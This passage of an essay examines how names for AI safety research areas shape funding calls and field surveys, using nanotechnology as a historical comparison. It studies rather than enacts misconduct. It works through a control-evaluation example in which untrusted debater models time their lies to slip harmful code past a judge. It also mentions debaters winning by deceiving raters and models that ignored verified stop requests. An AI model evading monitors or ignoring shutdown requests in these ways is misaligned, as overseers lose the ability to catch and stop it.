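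The team asked itself whether this was still mechanistic interpretability and answered that it wasn't. It then dismissed the question with the words "Semantics are unimportant here", and added that it didn't much care what anyone called the team. An appendix shows how far its scope had widened:

| | To understand or explain a model | For other purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the model's internals | Mechanistic interpretability | "Model internals", such as steering |
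| Doesn't use them | Black-box interpretability, such as reading written reasoning | Standard machine learning |

The team had worked almost entirely on research that was both mechanistic and interpretability. It now also includes research that is only one of the two, and describes the change as a move from "mechanistic AND interpretability" to "mechanistic OR interpretability". The old definition would have excluded the steering in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, which is mechanistic but not interpretability, and the Gemini shutdown experiment, which is interpretability but not mechanistic.

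This is the best first-hand evidence for the view that the question a group organises around matters more than its label. The team changed its success criterion and its usual methods without first changing its name. By the team's own account, funding doesn't explain the change either, because Google gives the team a lot of autonomy and the team wasn't trying to prove its commercial value. ARC similarly adopted a more specific goal under its old name, although it still wants complete explanations.

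The same post also contains evidence that names matter. The team urged researchers not to limit themselves to work that "looks like" classic mechanistic interpretability, advice they would not need if the category did not influence their choices. The label had also helped determine who was on the team and what they were good at, and the team still chooses problems to suit those skills. The new approach was supposed to make labels unimportant, but within weeks of the announcement, the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) listed it as a separate agenda called "pragmatic interpretability".

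Other researchers already used the term "downstream tasks" for nearly the same thing as proxy tasks. The team preferred "proxy" partly because the word would remind people that the task was not their real goal. The team evidently expected a name that researchers use every day to affect how they think, even though it didn't care about its own name.

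## How funders and field surveys sort the same research

In early 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a US funding programme for work on structures a few billionths of a metre across. Many scientists already studied such structures and called their work materials science or chemistry. After the announcement they put "nanotechnology" in their grant proposals, and research institutes added it to their names. Publishers had launched 18 journals devoted to the subject by 1998 and 165 by 2010.

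Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, call "nanotechnology" an umbrella term, a broad label that groups different lines of research and connects them to something policymakers want. In their account, such a label at first brings scientists money with few conditions, but sponsors later point to the promises made under it and ask for results. NanoNed, a publicly funded Dutch consortium, presented its work as basic research with some possible applications, but its successor had to relate much of its research to energy, water, health or food.

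Rip and Voß compare nanotechnology, which promises technical opportunities, with sustainability research, which starts from a problem. Nanotechnology became an established field under that name, but sustainability research only partly did, because "global change research", "earth system science" and "sustainability science" were competing names for the same area. This fits the idea, drawn from Maslow, that research named for its method finds support more easily. But it is only one comparison, and "nanotechnology" isn't much like a method name such as "debate", since it specifies a size and covers many techniques.

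People can easily borrow a label this loose. Granqvist, Grodal and Woolley, in *Hedging Your Bets*, interviewed 59 executives at 51 firms between 2004 and 2006, when government money for nanotechnology had risen sharply. They found that 31 of the firms worked at a scale of 1 to 100 nanometres, the usual definition of nanotechnology. Of the executives at those firms, 46% claimed the label. At the other firms, 25% claimed it and 46% hedged, using it with some audiences and avoiding it with others. One chief executive used her company's full name, Advanced NanoSupply, when she wanted to create excitement, and only the initials at other times.

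Granqvist and colleagues found no significant relationship between what a firm could do and how its executives used the word. This is weak evidence that no relationship existed, because the sample was small and the gap between 46% and 25% is sizable. It is better evidence that the word was an unreliable guide for investors. Woolley had earlier found that only 298 of 1,682 firms in five nanotechnology directories had the relevant capabilities.

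The closest evidence on scientists is Lo's *Selling science* (2015), which examines nano-related grants that the US National Science Foundation awarded from 1976 to 2005. Joining a field's most active area and connecting a project to several existing fields could both help scientists win resources. Both strategies also had drawbacks, and their benefits shrank as the field became accepted. The benefits and drawbacks were larger for less experienced scientists, so newcomers to a new field have the most reason to think about how they describe their work.

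The search for support also changed the field's goal. *How Does a Grand Challenge Become Displaced?*, a study in the Academy of Management Journal, follows five communities from 1986 to 2005. The original goal was molecular manufacturing, Eric Drexler's vision of building things molecule by molecule. The strategies that won support for this goal also helped to replace it with less ambitious ones. According to Rip and Voß, dismissing Drexler's project as science fiction became common once the US programme had made the label valuable. McDermott's argument predicts this kind of shrinking for ambitious names.

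### OpenAI's Superalignment team and its grants

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The company named the team for its aim, aligning superhuman AI, and set a four-year deadline for solving the core technical problems. OpenAI also promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then.

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted about ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, and the company broke up the team and moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Its ambitious aim had helped it win a large promise of computing power, but gave the researchers no way to hold the company to that promise. The team also ended before its own deadline, so no one could judge it by that. Its work on weak supervisors survived because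 researchers elsewhere took up the experimental set-up, which didn't depend on the team or its name.

The team had also invited outsiders to work on the problem. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a call from late 2023, offered $10 million from the company and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could get $150,000 for a year, half of it for computing and research costs. Applicants did not need experience in alignment research.

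OpenAI named three directions of particular interest. "Interpretability" and "scalable oversight" are aims, but "weak-to-strong generalization" is harder to place because it refers to an effect that researchers observe in one kind of experiment. Burns and Izmailov, who led OpenAI's paper on that effect, contributed to the call, so the people who did the research also helped write the heading.

Under "scalable oversight," OpenAI asked how AI systems could help people evaluate the outputs of other AI systems, which is a narrower question than the name suggests. Training human reviewers better without using AI would have fallen outside that question, even though it pursues the aim of scalable oversight.

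### Twenty-one headings and two questions

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) was larger and much more detailed. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, expected to spend about $40 million over five months, typically in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. It listed 21 research areas, starred its favourites and warned that it would set a high bar for a few others.

Some headings name a problem or desired result, such as "Reward hacking of human oversight". Others name a technique, such as "Activation monitoring", which means training probes on a model's activations to catch harmful behaviour. "White-box estimation of rare misbehavior" names both, and "Alternatives to adversarial training" names only a technique to replace.

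| What the heading names | Headings | Favourites | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A problem, property or result | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| A technique | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Both, or neither clearly | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Several headings are borderline. "Robust unlearning" counts as a result here because Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the guide to the 21 areas, defines it by whether an adversary can recover the erased information. The high-bar headings are more clearly aims: more transparent architectures, conceptual clarity about the risks, and "New moonshots for aligning superintelligence". So applications under the most ambitious aim on this funder's list faced a higher bar, contrary to what the story of the General Problem Solver suggests.

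None of the six agendas had its own heading. Debate and scalable oversight came under "Control evaluations", and steering was one of several uses under "Applications of white-box techniques". The heading on rare misbehaviour describes almost exactly ARC's problem of estimating the chance of an output too rare to find by random sampling. The call's summary of the areas doesn't mention corrigibility. Researchers who wanted this money had to describe their agenda in the funder's terms.

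Open Philanthropy said its list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and was not a ranking of the most important work. It would prioritise proposals that fitted the list but expected to fund some that didn't. It might also ask applicants to connect their work to one of two motivations, making near-human-level AI agents safe or finding techniques that still work on superintelligence. The computer scientist Huan Sun won two grants under the call, according to a September 2025 announcement reproduced by Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities.

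The UK AI Security Institute's fund, *The Alignment Project*, sorted research much less finely. Its July 2025 launch notice on a government grants site gives two priority questions. The first is how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and the second is how to design systems that don't attempt them. Both are aims, and the fund invited applicants from any discipline, including cognitive science and information theory.

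Selection had two stages. Applicants first sent in an expression of interest. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to improve their proposals with help from an assigned "research sponsor".

The fund began with £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. That month, British ministers announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Divided among 60 projects, £27 million is about £450,000 each. The government then expected a second round, but the UK AI Security Institute has since said it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

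The fund uses "alignment" as an umbrella term. Its backers include Canadian and Australian government bodies, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and several charities, which would probably find it harder to agree on a technique than on a broad aim. The term also covers more than some researchers would accept. Christiano's narrow definition excludes preventing a system from doing the harm it is attempting, because the system still isn't trying to do what its operators want.

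### One debate experiment under four headings

In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, debates between language models raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88%. The researchers could have applied to either OpenAI or Open Philanthropy to fund a follow-up, but they would have had to show each funder something different.

For OpenAI's "scalable oversight", the design could stay mostly the same. AI systems helped people evaluate answers, and the rise in accuracy measures how much they helped. The obvious next step would be harder tasks.

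To fit the work under "Control evaluations", which treat the AI systems as possible saboteurs, the researchers would have to rebuild the experiment. Open Philanthropy's guide lists Khan and colleagues' debate protocol among those the funder would like to see tested this way. Applicants must choose tasks that resemble valuable real work and give a malicious model a chance to do harm. A blue team designs the procedure, in this case a debate. A red team then decides how the untrusted models will behave and tries to achieve a harmful side goal before the blue team turns them off.

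Suppose the debaters review changes to a company's software, the judge catches 88% of lies, and the blue team shuts the system down at the first lie caught. A red team that lies at random has a 12% chance of getting one harmful change approved and about a 1.4% chance of getting two approved in a row. But a competent red team would choose when to lie. If it can recognise the one change in fifty on which the judge does no better than chance, and lies only about that one, it succeeds half the time. This weakness would barely show in the judge's average accuracy.

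Under the heading "Reward hacking of human oversight", researchers would focus on the 12% of debates that the judges got wrong. Open Philanthropy wanted to know when AI systems trick human raters into giving them undeserved scores, so the researchers would need to find out how debaters had won while lying and whether further training made them use those tactics more. Kenton and colleagues studied this kind of failure in an experiment where a model learned to pose as its own judge, but the judge was another AI model.

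Open Philanthropy would reject the experiment in its current form under "Alternatives to adversarial training". Eligible projects must improve a single model's worst-case behaviour without relying on external monitors, and a debate that checks a model's answers is such a monitor. Debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 might qualify, because it trains a model that people later use on its own.

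So one technique has four success criteria. The most demanding one comes under the heading "control evaluations", which names a kind of test rather than an aim. Maslow would expect people working under such a name to take their criterion from the technique. Open Philanthropy avoided this by writing the problem into its eligibility rules, which suggests that a funder can set a demanding standard whether it names the research by aim or by method.

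### What the money can't show about cause

These calls don't show that a name caused anyone to receive money. If Open Philanthropy spent more on control evaluations than on corrigibility, the reason could be the name, the quality of the applicants, the merits of the work, or the expertise of the evaluators, who also wrote the headings.

Award announcements also leave out rejected applications. Without those, an outsider can't tell whether a debate project is more likely to be funded when its applicants call it scalable oversight. Lo's study has the same limit, since it covers only grants that the National Science Foundation had awarded.

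Even complete records would be hard to interpret, because applicants change their research plans as well as how they describe them. Rip and Voß describe scientists who anticipate the policy agenda and adjust both the content and terminology of their proposals. At the Alignment Project, shortlisted applicants revised their proposals with an adviser the funder assigned, so the final wording may reflect the funder's preferences as well as the applicants'.

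Funders' calls for proposals also cover only part of the money spent on alignment research. Companies pay for most work on RLHF and its successors from their own budgets, so a decision to hire ten more engineers for that work never appears under a heading in a call.

A funder could test the effect of names directly by giving reviewers the same proposal under one of two titles chosen at random, such as "Debate between language models" and "Supervising AI on tasks people can't judge", and comparing the scores. Any difference would have to come from the title, because nothing else would vary.

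### How a yearly survey draws its lines

The yearly survey that listed "pragmatic interpretability" as an agenda in 2025 sorts research but does not fund it. In *Methodology*, its editors ask what makes something an agenda and answer "Similar methods, similar aims, or something sociological about leaders and collaborators". The 2025 edition covers the year to 30 November and lists about 70 agendas.

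The editors gave more weight to methods that year. They had previously divided the work mainly into "control" and "understanding", which are both aims a researcher might have. They now divide it into "black-box" and "white-box" work, depending on whether researchers look inside the model. They also described the new list as "less charisma-based and more about solution type".

The new division splits work on some aims between two categories. A researcher who wants to extract a secret from a model can train a probe on its activations, which is white-box, or write the first words of its answer and let it continue, which is black-box. Someone looking for the best way to extract secrets has to search both categories. The editors reduce this problem by listing the same work in several places. They also tried using software to group the papers automatically but weren't impressed by the results,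 so the categories still reflect their own judgement.

The six agendas are hard to find in the survey under their usual names:

| Agenda | Nearest entries in 2025 | Works listed |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | Other corrigibility | 9 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Extracting latent knowledge | 9 |
| | Heuristic explanations | 5 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AIs improving AIs | 8 |
| | Weak-to-strong generalization | 4 |
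| RLHF | Iterative alignment at post-train-time | 16 |
| Debate | Debate | 6 |
| Activation steering | Activation engineering | 15 |
| | Inference-time steering | 4 |

Only debate has an entry under its exact name. The entry for latent knowledge covers attempts to read a model's beliefs from its activations, while ARC's current work is listed separately under heuristic explanations, which reflects how far the two had diverged. Scalable oversight is split into methods, which are grouped with debate under "Make AI solve it".

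The number of works listed is a poor measure of effort. The editors guess that more than 500 full-time staff work on "iterative alignment", which includes RLHF and other ways of adjusting a model by its outputs, and that most of the industry funds it. Yet the post-training entry lists only 16 works, one more than the entry for activation engineering. Companies don't publish most of their post-training work, whereas academics who steer small open models usually publish their results.

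Names also affect which papers the editors find. They collected papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, everything by about 120 safety researchers, forum posts, and several people's lists of links. A paper on steering vectors by researchers outside that group could easily be missing if its abstract used none of these phrases, though including "AI safety" there would have made it a candidate.

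The totals are also a poor measure of the field's growth. The 2025 survey has about 800 links, compared with about 300 in 2024. The editors estimate that the field grows by around 20% a year, which would have brought the total to only about 360, so most of the increase probably came from a more thorough search. They don't collect funding figures, so their counts can't be used to tell whether funders favor one kind of name.

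### Ngo's definition by qualities

The editors also recorded each agenda's position on a three-by-three grid devised by Richard Ngo. Ngo wanted to define alignment research by the qualities of the work. Defining it by its effects seemed hopeless to him, because discoveries turn out to be useful in unexpected ways and researchers disagree about which effects are good.

One axis of the grid runs from the average case through a pessimistic case to the worst case. The other runs from engineering, which tries to make things work, towards a scientific understanding of the cognition inside a system. Ngo called research near the corner where the worst case meets the study of cognition "alignment research", and research near the opposite corner "capabilities research". Ngo considers most machine learning neither, because it improves performance on narrow tasks.

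This sorting does not follow the names of agendas. ARC's 2021 report on latent knowledge belongs near the alignment corner because ARC demanded a method for finding out what a model knows even in the worst case. Later experiments under the same name measured how often a probe was right, which moves them towards the average case. Khan and colleagues' debate experiment would move towards the worst case if somebody repeated it as a control evaluation. InstructGPT belongs near the capabilities corner if judged by its main measure, how often raters preferred its answers, although OpenAI presented it as alignment research.

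A commenter proposed defining alignment research more simply, as work whose primary goal is to make AI systems aligned. Ngo objected that someone could read all of Chris Olah's interpretability papers and still not know whether they counted as alignment research. Ngo also thought that under this definition grants would go only to people who "express the right shibboleths". The commenter replied that grantmakers should ignore applicants' intentions and judge whether the proposed research looks useful for alignment.

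That advice is sensible, but following it again requires predicting effects, which is difficult. Ngo's criteria are easier to check in a proposal, although Ngo admitted that the exact placement of each subfield is subjective. The criteria also undervalue some useful work, such as the tests of how often models obey a stop request. Those tests mostly measure average behaviour, but they still revealed that some models ignored requests whose source they had verified. A funder who adopted Ngo's criteria would also have to expect applicants to start writing "worst-case" in their abstracts, as chemists once started writing "nanotechnology" in theirs.
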